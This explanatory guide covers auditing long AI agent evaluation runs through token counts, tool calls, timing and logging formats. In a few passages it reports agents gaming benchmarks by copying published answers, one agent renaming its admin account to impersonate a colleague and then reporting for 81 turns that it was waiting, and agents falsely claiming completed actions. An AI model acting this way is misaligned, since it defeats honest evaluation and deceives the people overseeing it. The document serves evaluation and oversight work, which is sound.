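# Auditing long AI agent runs with token counts, tool calls, timing and reasoning-to-action ratios

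## What a long agent run leaves behind, and why it is rarely read in full

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it stops or is interrupted. Companies, universities and government institutes test agents on tasks whose outcomes can be checked, such as repairing a program or breaking into a practice server, and count how many the agent completes. One attempt by one agent at one task is called a run. Short runs take seconds, but long ones take hours or days and can leave records longer than anyone on the evaluation team will read. Evaluators therefore also measure how much text the agent processed, how many tool calls it made, how long it took and how much it reasoned before each action. Auditing a run with these run-level metrics means using them to decide how far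 to trust its score and which parts of its record someone should read.

Two layers of software surround the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the scaffold as the tools, prompts and feedback loops, and the evaluation harness as the infrastructure that hosts the agent's working environment, tracks its model calls and handles grading. The full record of a run is its transcript, which contains the instructions, model text, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs.

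### One short run

In this invented example, an agent must report how many rows of a sales file lack a date. It has a shell for running commands and a submit function for handing in the answer. The transcript opens with a system message (general instructions and descriptions of the tools) and a user message (the task). The model's first message contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. This call requests a shell command that lists the files. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the transcript as a tool message. Next the model tries a short Python script, but the tool message contains an error because the machine lacks a library the script needs. An ordinary text command then produces the count, 17. The model submits 17 and the grader marks it correct.

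Beside the messages, the harness logs figures like these:

| Model call | Tokens in | Tokens out | Of which reasoning | Tool | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 80 | 50 | shell | file list | 3 |
| 2 | 620 | 120 | 70 | shell | error | 5 |
| 3 | 840 | 90 | 40 | shell | 17 | 4 |
| 4 | 940 | 50 | 20 | submit | accepted | 2 |

A token is the unit in which models read and write text, and OpenAI puts it at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Reasoning tokens are those the model generates while reasoning, before it answers or acts. The columns add up to four tool calls, one error, 14 seconds and 180 reasoning tokens for the run, or 45 reasoning tokens per tool call. The transcript is 990 tokens long, but the cumulative count is 3,240 because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model at every call, so early text is counted again each time.

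The grader's mark doesn't record the missing library. That omission is minor here, but it would matter a good deal if the same missing library broke thirty other tasks.

Terminology varies between groups. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and gives "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for a transcript. It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the booking database holds no reservation, so even a complete transcript may need checking against outside evidence.

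### How long reading would take

Run length varies widely between tests. In a talk hosted by AI Engineer (2026), the company Andon Labs put typical runs at about 10 turns for benchmarks such as τ-bench (a customer-service test), 75 for SWE-Bench Pro (a programming test), and 2,000 for its own Vending-Bench 2. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

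The better-documented figures come from the original version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which agents emailed suppliers, stocked the machine, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2. A run lasted 2,000 messages unless the agent went bankrupt first, and most runs used around 25 million tokens over five to ten hours. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token, that is 18.75 million words. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2024) estimated from 190 studies that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading one run would take about 1,300 hours, or 33 weeks at forty hours a week.

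That answer is far too high, because the model received up to 30,000 tokens of earlier history on each pass through the loop, so most of the 25 million tokens are repeated text. Two of the paper's figures allow a guess at how much was new. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 30,000-token window filled after 51 simulated days on average, and runs lasted about 124 days (sales stopped on day 102, 82.2% of the way through). If text accumulated at a steady rate, a whole run held some 73,000 tokens, or just under four hours of reading. This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since it leaves out the messages of the sub-agent that did the physical work and averages over very uneven runs.

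The number of runs can also make reading hopeless. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks in a single harness, which produced 21,730 runs and 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The token total includes history that the scaffolds sent more than once. *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of agents' work on scientific ideas, gives a cleaner count of 92.19 million tokens of message text for 1,170 runs, or about 79,000 per run.

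The other reason is that some agents now write far more within a single run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them by the sub-agents. This total counts only tokens that models wrote, so the discount for repeated history does not apply.

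| What the count covers | Tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One Vending-Bench run, all tokens processed | 25 million | 1,300 hours |
| The same run, new text only (estimate) | 73,000 | 4 hours |
| Average leaderboard run, all tokens processed | 115,000 | 6 hours |
| All 21,730 leaderboard runs, all tokens processed | 2.5 billion | 131,000 hours (66 working years) |
| All 1,170 IdeaTrail runs, message text | 92 million | 4,800 hours (2.4 working years) |
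| One research-paper run, text generated | 13 million | 680 hours (17 weeks) |

Even if nine-tenths of the leaderboard's tokens were repetition, one reader working 2,000 hours a year would need six and a half years to read the rest. That estimate uses a reading speed for ordinary prose, which is generous because much of a transcript is code, file listings and error messages. A reviewer also has to connect events that may be hundreds of pages apart, often using specialist knowledge, which is why Pilditch and colleagues write of a "human attention bottleneck".

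Evaluators have mostly given up on reading everything. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 transcripts from the institute's cybersecurity tests, many of them as long as a novel. Andon Labs, which also runs real vending machines with agents, could check nearly every customer conversation by hand in 2025, but its *Safety Report August 2025* calls monitoring every token of model output that way "unsustainable". For their study of failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues dropped seven transcripts of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". At four characters per token, that cut-off is about 50,000 tokens, less than the estimate for a single Vending-Bench run.

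### Why a pass or fail mark is not enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark score supports a decision about an agent only through a chain of inferences, and that each inference can fail without changing the score. If they are right, relying on the grader when nobody can read the transcripts is risky.

An agent's benchmark score can overstate its capability. In the leaderboard's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and copied the answer. Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer, and judged 25 of them faulty because of answer keys that broke the airline's own policy, ambiguous instructions or database errors. On average, 13 agents completed 20.8% of the tasks on all five attempts, and 40.0%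 once the faulty tasks were removed. What counts as faulty is partly a matter of judgement. An independent manual check at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, and the two checks agreed on 41 of the 50. The exact size of the correction is therefore uncertain, but neither check seems to support the original scores.

An agent may have the skill that a benchmark measures and still disappoint in practice. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions to SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. In their own airline study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often. That ratio is rough because the comparison rests on only 13 tasks.

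The remaining inference is from capability to safe use. A coding agent that fails through a syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a branch of the repository. Two agents that succeed also get the same score, even if one of them took an action that its operator would never have allowed.

It is fair to object that a better benchmark might have been the answer for τ-Bench Airline, since careful construction could have prevented the faults in its tasks. But people found those faults by examining logs, and Kirgis and colleagues add that designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. A second objection, that a success counts however the agent reached it, seems weaker because a benchmark exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. An answer copied from a public dataset predicts little about how the agent will do on questions whose answers nobody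 has published.

Reviewing a long transcript takes far fewer tokens than producing it, because the agent processes its history again at every step, while a reviewing model needs to read the transcript only a few times. On the estimate above, one pass over a Vending-Bench run uses about a three-hundredth of the tokens that the run consumed. This weakens the more serious objection, which is that long transcripts are expensive to analyse, even with a language model, and the money could buy more runs instead.

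Evaluators audit a run to find out whether the test measured what it was meant to measure and what the agent did. The first question is usually about rates, such as the share of failures caused by a broken tool, so false alarms matter as well as missed cases. For the second, a single confirmed incident can be enough, so the main danger is missing it.

In one of the transcripts that Wang and colleagues discuss, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It was logged into the office chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes. Either figure might lead an evaluator to notice the waiting, but neither distinguishes the renaming, which the agent never reversed,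 from any other action.

### Metrics, scanners and readers

Evaluators can inspect runs using metrics, scanners or human readers. Metrics cover every run and take almost no resources to compute, but they don't capture what the text means. Scanners, which are programs or language models that search transcripts for a defined pattern, can also cover every run, but they find only what someone has thought to define. Human readers can notice things nobody defined, but only in the few transcripts they have time to read.

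The worst o3-mini run in Vending-Bench illustrates what each level of review contributes. It ended with a net worth of $369, down from $500, which on its own suggests poor business sense. A count of successful tool calls would have shown none in about the last 1,300 messages. A scanner could have searched those messages for tool names and found the model writing in plain text that it would now advance to the next day, but never issuing the call. Learning how the trouble began requires reading the earlier messages. Backlund and Petersson report that the agent had treated goods in transit as delivered, then looked for someone who could resolve the supposed problem.

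Pilditch and colleagues built their software around a similar division. Some of its scanners only extract recorded events and token counts, while others ask a language model to label what the agent was doing. Every label links to the passage it came from so that a reviewer can check it. For the research-paper run, the combined view showed mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses, a pattern that someone reading only the finished manuscript could easily miss.

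The levels work best when auditors use the quicker ones to choose which transcripts to read. In their airline study, Kirgis and colleagues first picked out tasks that fewer than 5% of attempts solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, before reading any transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading some transcripts of different lengths in full. For the rest, it recommends looking at the start and end of a run or at about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. For agents, it suggests picking runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

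## Deciding what to record and how to count it

Evaluators can only pick out the runs that hit a token limit, or that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, if their harness recorded those facts for every run. Some facts are hard to recover later, because a saved conversation contains the agent's tool calls but usually doesn't include how long the agent waited for an overloaded provider or how much of its input came from a cache. It is therefore worth choosing which fields to record before the first run. Recording many fields does little harm, since they take up almost no space compared with the transcript.

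### A minimal record for each run

The fields below are enough for most of the checks that evaluators make.

| Field | What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Task, attempt number, model, scaffold version, settings such as reasoning effort | Grouping runs that are fair to compare |
| Input tokens | All tokens sent to the model, summed over its calls | Measuring how much text the model processed |
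| Cached input tokens | Tokens that the provider read from its cache, and tokens it wrote there | Explaining the cost |
| Output tokens | All tokens the model generated | Measuring how much the model wrote |
| Reasoning tokens | The part of the output that went on reasoning | Measuring how much the agent reasoned |
| Messages | A count for each role (model, user, tool) | Finding replies without a tool call |
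| Tool calls | A count for each tool | Seeing what kind of work the agent did |
| Tool errors | A count for each tool, with the error text | Finding broken tools |
| Retries | Failed requests and their status codes | Telling a slow agent from an overloaded provider |
| Times | Start and end of the run, of each model call and of each tool call | Working out where the time went |
| Cost | The amount charged, with the price list and its date | Budgeting and comparing models |
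| Sub-agents | An identifier, the parent agent and all the fields above for each one | Attributing work to the agent that did it |
| End reason | Submission, giving up, error, human stop, or which limit the run hit | Telling a finished run from an interrupted one |

The reason a run ended takes one word to store and is probably the easiest field to forget. Two runs can both stop after 2 million tokens, one because the agent submitted an answer and the other because it hit a limit. In the second case, 2 million is only a lower bound on how many tokens the agent would have used.

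An audit should record tool calls alongside token counts. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents tried to speed up a piece of GPU code. The last improvement came at 231 million tokens, but the agents continued until they had used a billion, and 98% of their final 1,500 sessions contained no tool calls. Someone who saw only the token total would think the search had lasted about four times as long as it did.

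Cost is a separate field because tokens don't all have the same price. In Zhang and colleagues' system, one agent assigns experiments and others run them. The coordinating agent used 0.24–0.51% of the tokens but accounted for 1.2–2.3% of the model cost, so its tokens were four or five times as expensive as the average. Both kinds of agent ran on the same model in the main experiments, so the difference presumably comes from the mix of tokens, since output usually costs more than input and cached input costs less.

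When a provider doesn't report a figure, the field should be left empty rather than set to zero. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It gives no token count for one model, MiniMax M3. A zero would have made that model appear to use the fewest tokens in the comparison.

### How Inspect and OpenTelemetry store these fields

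The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that writes a log for every test. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes the format. In Inspect, a "task" is a whole set of problems and a "sample" is one of them, so a run is one sample, or one repetition of it. The top of the log holds the settings, the aggregate scores and the input and output token counts for each model. The samples follow with their inputs, outputs and scores. A log can reach several gigabytes, so Inspect can load just the top part or a short summary of each sample.

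In an Inspect log, a status of "success" means that the evaluation finished, whether or not the agent solved anything. Inspect stores the error from a single run with that run's sample, so the evaluator has to check the samples to find out which runs crashed.

For most of the large providers, Inspect also stores an identifier and a status code for every request behind a response, including retries. By default, it saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, so an evaluator who wants to recheck a provider's token figures later should switch on full logging. The log also timestamps every model call and tool call, and records each sample's total time and its working time, which leaves out certain waits. Inspect keeps an additional trace log for diagnosing problems such as a command that hangs. This log has an entry for the start and the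 end of each model call, tool call and command, according to UK AISI's *Tracing*. Inspect also has separate limits for messages, tokens, turns, elapsed time, working time and cost.

When an evaluator restarts an interrupted test, Inspect writes a second log and reuses the samples that had already finished. Adding up the samples in both logs counts the finished samples twice. Reading only the new log can miss the tokens that interrupted runs used before they stopped, which matters when calculating what the evaluation cost.

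Tools built on top of Inspect can hide individual agent runs. MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments, adds up an Inspect task's tokens for each model and counts its model calls and tool calls. But an MLflow "run" covers a whole task, so one attempt that made 900 calls can go unnoticed among a hundred that made 20 each. The per-sample tables are better for auditing.

OpenTelemetry is a general standard for monitoring software, and its conventions give every field a fixed name so that different tools can read the same data. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation such as a model call. The fields `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` record token counts, and separate fields count input tokens that the provider reads from or writes to a cache. OpenTelemetry defines reasoning tokens as "output tokens used for reasoning", so they are part of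 the output. Other fields record a tool's name and type. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends these conventions from model calls to agents.

The harness has to log why a run ended, because the finish reasons of individual model calls don't show this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists a finish reason, such as "stop" or "length", among the fields for a model call, but it only records why one response ended. An agent that makes 200 calls produces at least 200 finish reasons, and all of them can be "stop" even if the harness cut the run off after an hour.

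These conventions are changing quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.40 added fields for cached tokens, version 1.41 added a field for reasoning tokens, and OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository. A log without reasoning tokens may just come from older software. An earlier edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI Metrics* recommends reporting token usage only where the count is "readily available", so some logs will probably lack token counts.

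When a run has several agents, the log also needs to show which agent did what. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple scheme that works on different agent platforms. It records an event when the application starts and ends, when each agent starts and finishes, and for every model call and tool use in between. In the research-paper run described earlier, sub-agents wrote 89% of the tokens, so a record of the main agent alone would have missed most of the work.

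### How 305,000 tokens of text become 30.85 million

Suppose an agent makes 200 model calls. Its prompt, which contains the instructions, tool descriptions and task, is 5,000 tokens long. Each step adds 1,500 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,000. The first call sends 5,000 tokens to the model, the second sends 6,500 and the last sends 303,500. The total input is

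200 × 5,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 199) = 1,000,000 + 29,850,000 = 30,850,000 tokens.

The distinct text is much shorter, at 5,000 + 200 × 1,500 = 305,000 tokens for one prompt and 200 steps, so the model processed each token about a hundred times on average. Output adds only 100,000 tokens to the cumulative total.

For *N* calls, a prompt of *P* tokens and *d* new tokens a step, the cumulative input is *N* × *P* + *d* × *N* × (*N* − 1) / 2. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. An agent that takes 400 such steps produces about twice as much text, 605,000 tokens, but processes almost four times as much, 121.7 million. Splitting the same text into smaller steps also increases the cumulative input. If the agent produces the original 305,000 tokens in 400 steps of 750 tokens each, its cumulative input is 61.85 million, about double the first figure.

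Log files have the same problem if they save the full input of every call. Newer versions of Inspect store repeated messages only once. UK AISI reports that this and better compression make the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, and the reduction is greater for longer tasks.

Providers deal with the repetition by caching. They keep the results of processing a text for a while and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. This makes the repeated part cheaper and usually faster, but it doesn't shorten the request, so the cumulative and distinct counts stay the same. If the cache works perfectly, 303,500 of the 30.85 million input tokens are new and the other 30.55 million come from the cache. Assuming cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input would cost as much as 3.36 million uncached tokens.

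Summarising the history changes the counts. Suppose the scaffold has the model write a 5,000-token summary after every 50 calls, then continues with only the prompt and the latest summary. The agent's own calls send 9.1 million tokens, and the three summary calls send another 250,000. Cumulative input falls by 70%, while distinct text grows slightly because the summaries are new text.

| Arrangement | Distinct text | Cumulative input | Of which cached |
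|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no cache | 305,000 | 30.85 million | 0 |
| Full history, perfect cache | 305,000 | 30.85 million | 30.55 million |
| Summary every 50 calls, perfect cache | 320,000 | 9.35 million | 9.03 million |

If the conversation is summarized during a run and the harness saves only the final version, everything before the last summary is lost, and a count of the saved text will be far too low. To avoid this, the harness has to save messages as they arrive.

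An agent probably acts differently when its history is shortened, but the arithmetic assumes that it doesn't. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested this on 260 office, coding, security and web tasks. After each step they deleted most of the agent's latest reasoning, choosing the most predictable passages, and kept its actions and the tool results. Input tokens fell by 25.5%, output tokens by 14.4% and cache reads by 33.3%, while the average score rose slightly from 0.699 to 0.718. Output fell even though the method only deletes text that the model has already written, so the agents must have behaved differently afterwards. Deleting all of the reasoning didn't always give the shortest run. Two runs with different summarising rules therefore differ in how the agent behaves, as well as in how much history it keeps.

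### Common miscounts

Different tools count "input" tokens differently. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *DecompGym*, where they asked 12 models to write solvers for optimisation problems, each in its own provider's coding tool. In OpenAI's Codex, the input figure includes cached tokens. Anthropic's Claude Code records ordinary input, cache writes and cache reads in separate fields, which must all be included in the total. For the 200-call run above, adding only "input" and "output" would give 30.95 million tokens from a Codex-style log but at most 0.4 million from a Claude Code-style log.

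Adding reasoning tokens to output tokens is another easy mistake. The output figure in both of those tools already includes reasoning tokens, so the sum counts them twice. Google's tool was less clear because it didn't show how cache reads relate to input. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it reported averages per problem of 33,600 output tokens, 30,100 thinking tokens, 99,700 cache reads and a total of 129,000. Output and cache reads alone add up to 133,300, so the reported total must leave some tokens out. Cheng and colleagues decided they couldn't form a comparable figure and left Gemini out of the token comparison, which seems right.

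Some providers charge for all of a model's reasoning but return only a summary of it, or none. Counting tokens in the transcript then gives too low a figure, possibly by a wide margin. For example, Gemini's thinking tokens would make up nine-tenths of its output if they were included in it. The provider's own count is better here, although the evaluator cannot check it against the text.

Models from different companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than another's from the same passage, every token count for that model will be 20% higher even when it writes no more text. For visible text, the evaluator can avoid this by running one tokenizer over all the transcripts or by counting characters, but neither method works for hidden reasoning.

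An agent can send several actions at once, so Aggarwal and colleagues keep three counts. A response is one completed reply from the model. A batch, which they also call a step, is one request to the computer that contains mouse, keyboard or waiting actions. An action is a single item in that request, such as a click or a typed string. Clicking on a field, typing a name and pressing Enter is three actions, which make one batch if the agent sends them together and three if it sends them one by one.

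The choice of what to count greatly affects comparisons. On Aggarwal and colleagues' version of OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort averaged 19.1 actions per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 20.0, which makes them look alike. But Astra sent its actions in an average of 5.9 batches, compared with 16.6 for Gemini. One setting of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, averaged 26 responses, 70 batches and 146 actions, and any of these could reasonably be reported as its number of steps. Batching also saves time. When the researchers allowed Astra only one action per response at its highest effort setting, its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127.

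The same ambiguity exists outside desktop tasks, since one shell command can chain ten operations that another agent would run separately. The scaffold also affects these counts, and can move them in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort generated 1,063 tokens per task when Aggarwal and colleagues called it directly and 3,191 when it ran inside Codex, but it sent fewer batches inside Codex (7.2 against 10.1).

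### Separating work from waiting

Wall-clock time is the time between two stated events, such as the agent's first action and its last. It includes model latency, which is the time between sending a request to the model and receiving the reply, and tool time, which is how long commands and other tools take to run. Working time is wall-clock time minus the waits for rate limits, retries and shared resources such as a free machine. A slow model and an overloaded provider can produce the same wall-clock time, but rerunning the test at a quieter hour removes only the delay caused by the overloaded provider.

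Published figures with the same name, such as "agent time", can be measured differently. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) report a median agent time of 12.4 minutes for Gemini 3.6 Flash on their training tasks. They measured from the first action to the last step, including all model calls, retries and commands, and excluded only the preparation of the sandbox (the isolated machine the agent works on) and the separate test at the end. Cheng and colleagues leave out pauses by the user, waits for scheduling or for the provider's usage limits, and calls that failed without producing an attempt. They report the time for judging and running the finished solvers separately. Aggarwal and colleagues calculate agent time by subtracting the time the computer took to carry out actions and return screenshots from the task time.

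An invented run of 65 minutes shows how far apart these rules can be.

| Part of the run | Minutes | Hu and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Aggarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the sandbox | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model producing replies | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Waiting for the provider's usage limit | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Running the agent's commands | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Final test | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
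| Agent time | | 57 | 45 | 42 |

Including the 15 minutes of commands in the middle column is an interpretation of Cheng and colleagues' rule. They told their agents not to run the solvers they wrote, so the question of whether to count command time hardly came up, but commands would fall inside the sessions they timed. On this reading, their rule is close to working time.

Each rule suits its purpose reasonably well. Hu and colleagues wanted to compare the length of tasks using a single model, so including the commands makes sense, though heavy load at the provider would lengthen their times. Comparing the 57 minutes in one paper with the 42 in another can mislead, because the papers count time differently. A harness that records the start and end of every model call, tool call and wait lets anyone calculate all three durations.

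Subtracting tool time doesn't show how fast an agent would be with faster tools. In the standard OSWorld software, a mouse click takes about 2.5 seconds, including a fixed 2-second pause that gives the program time to react. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version without the pause, which cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task. But GPT-6 Astra took longer overall, averaging 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5 over five repetitions. It sometimes received a screenshot taken before the program had reacted, and had to wait and ask for another. Current models may have too little experience with fast computers, in which case the effect could disappear with training.

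### When time and tokens disagree

Even with a single agent, time doesn't reliably predict token use. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna averaged 57 seconds of agent time per problem and GPT-6 Astra averaged 87, but Luna used 199,500 tokens to Astra's 85,700. Both ran in Codex, so different accounting rules can't explain the gap. Across the eleven models with comparable totals, the rank correlation between time and tokens was only 0.47, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically.

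Parallel sub-agents further weaken the link between elapsed time and token use, and they can lower or raise the token total. Suppose each step of the 200-call run takes 15 seconds, so a single agent finishes in 50 minutes. If ten sub-agents can split the work cleanly into 20 calls each, they finish in 5 minutes. Together they process 3.85 million input tokens, an eighth of the single agent's total, because none builds up a long history. If each of the ten takes all 200 steps instead, the run still lasts 50 minutes but uses 308.5 million tokens.

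Real systems lie in between. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of parallel agents from 1 to 15, elapsed time fell by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3, about half of what perfect sharing would give. They argue that long runs should have budgets in cumulative tokens, since a group of agents can use far more computation in an hour than one agent can. This is convincing for their own experiments, where the models and settings stay fixed, but weaker for comparisons between scaffolds. As the summarising example shows, a scaffold can cut cumulative tokens by 70% without the agent doing any less.

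Summing the time of all sub-agents gives another figure. The ten sub-agents that finish in 5 minutes use 50 minutes of agent time in total. The elapsed time is useful to someone waiting for a result, and the total agent time is useful to someone paying for machines. The evaluator can calculate both from the start and end times of each sub-agent.

The table below defines each measure. Anyone who publishes a figure should report the definition used, along with the model, scaffold and settings. Later sections use these counts to set limits and then to form ratios such as reasoning tokens per tool call.

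| Metric | Exact definition | Fair to compare across | What breaks the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | Tokens of text in the run, each counted once, including text that the scaffold later removed | Scaffolds, for one model | Different tokenizers, hidden reasoning, logs that keep only the final conversation |
| Cumulative tokens | Input plus output over all model calls, including cached input and sub-agents | Runs of one model in one scaffold | Summarising, smaller or larger steps, input figures that omit cached tokens |
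| Output tokens | All tokens the models generated, including reasoning | Runs and settings of one model | Different tokenizers, adding reasoning a second time |
| Reasoning tokens | The part of the output that the provider attributes to reasoning | Runs and settings of one model | Providers or older logs that don't report it, counting visible text only |
| Model calls | Completed responses, without failed requests | Runs in one scaffold | Counting retries, leaving out sub-agents |
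| Tool calls | Requests to run a tool, counted for each tool | Runs with the same tools | Several operations in one command, different sets of tools |
| Actions | Single operations inside the tool calls | Models with the same set of possible actions | Counting batches for one model and actions for another |
| Wall-clock time | Time between two stated events | Runs on the same machines, at a similar load, with the same number of parallel agents | Provider load, fixed pauses, different start and end events |
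| Working time | Wall-clock time minus waits for rate limits, retries and shared resources | The same, but also between busy and quiet periods | Different lists of excluded waits, parallel agents |
| Model latency | Time from each request to its reply, summed over calls | Runs with one provider in the same period | Retries inside the interval, changes in the provider's speed |
| Tool time | Time that tools take to run, summed over calls | Runs on the same machines | Fixed pauses, waits that the agent asked for |
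| Cost | Charges for all model calls at a stated price list | Models and scaffolds, on one date | Price changes, different cache discounts |

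## Setting limits and reporting scores with the effort behind them

Every harness needs a rule for ending runs that don't end on their own. An agent may be stuck in a loop, waiting for a reply that will never come, or slowly progressing toward an answer, and the evaluator usually can't tell which in advance. The rule also limits how much effort an agent can put into a task, so it affects the score and sometimes determines which of two agents scores higher.

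### Whom each limit favours

Evaluators limit tokens, steps, time or cost, and often combine two of them.

| Limit | Favours | Works against |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative tokens | Scaffolds that keep the history short, models that write little | Agents that take many small steps |
| Steps | Agents that think for a long time before acting or pack several operations into one step | Quick trial and error |
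| Wall-clock time | Fast models, quiet providers, parallel sub-agents | Slow tools, overloaded providers |
| Cost | Models with low prices, scaffolds that make good use of caching | Expensive models, even if they need few tokens |

A limit on steps or time can favour one setting of a model, while a limit on tokens favours another. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on desktop tasks at low and medium reasoning effort. At low effort it generated an average of 1,598 tokens per task but took 56 steps and 492 seconds, partly because it repeated actions that had already failed, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. At medium effort it generated 4,125 tokens but took 32.5 steps and 268 seconds. A limit of 40 steps or six minutes would therefore stop the average low-effort run but not the average medium-effort one, while a limit of 2,500 generated tokens would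 do the opposite. Medium effort also scored much higher (57.6% against 33.6%), so the token limit would penalise the better setting.

Step limits vary a lot even within one project. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the agent that answers web research questions in AssistantBench can take 20 steps, while the general-purpose agent that Kapoor and colleagues built for other benchmarks can take 200. Twenty steps leave little room for checking an answer against a second website.

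Cost can rule out a model before any run starts. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, would cost about $20,000, half of what they spent on the whole project. They tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

### What a limit-stopped run shows

When a limit stops a run, the evaluator learns only that the agent didn't finish within that limit. The agent might have needed one more minute or might never have finished. A larger budget doesn't always help, since the coding run described earlier used more than 700 million tokens after its last improvement.

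How much a tight token limit undermines a score depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if a cybersecurity test is supposed to measure an agent's general ability to carry out attacks, such a limit makes the score a poor measure of that ability. If the test claims only to measure one model in one scaffold with one budget, the score is accurate, but it may not predict what the agent would do with a larger budget.

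Runs stopped by a limit also distort averages of effort. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 5 million tokens. Six finish after 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 million tokens, and the limit stops the other four. Dropping those four gives a mean of 2.3 million, which is too low. Counting each of them as 5 million gives 3.4 million, which is only a lower bound. The median avoids this problem here because it lies halfway between the fifth and sixth runs, at 3.5 million, however many tokens the last four would have used. Once the limit stops more than half of the runs, the median becomes a lower bound too.

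Some tasks have no natural finish. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents tried to make programs faster or more complete, and a common token counter stopped every run. The score was the best solution found so far, so reaching the limit didn't count as a failure. These runs still need a stated budget, because the best solution can keep improving as agents use more tokens.

### How much the budget can change a score

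The clearest evidence comes from Folkerts and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026), who tested agents on cyber attacks that require many steps. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the tests found that performance rose log-linearly with token use up to 50 million tokens, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the score. For example, an agent might solve 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 30% with 2 million and 40% with 4 million. Each ten-point gain would then take twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

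Kirgis and colleagues conclude that most evaluations underestimate what agents could do in an unconstrained deployment. That seems right for a well-funded attacker, who can keep paying as long as the agent makes progress. It is less convincing for ordinary commercial use, where users also set budgets and may well stop a run earlier than the evaluator did.

Limits can also exaggerate small differences between agents. Kirgis and colleagues, citing the leaderboard, warn that if most failures come from interrupted runs, a small gain in efficiency may produce a large difference in accuracy. In an invented example, agent A can solve every task in a set in 40 to 60 minutes, with the times spread evenly over that range. Agent B does the same work in 10% less time, so it takes 36 to 54 minutes. With a 45-minute limit, A solves 25% of the tasks and B solves 50%, and someone who saw only those scores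 would probably think B was twice as capable. With a one-hour limit, both solve every task.

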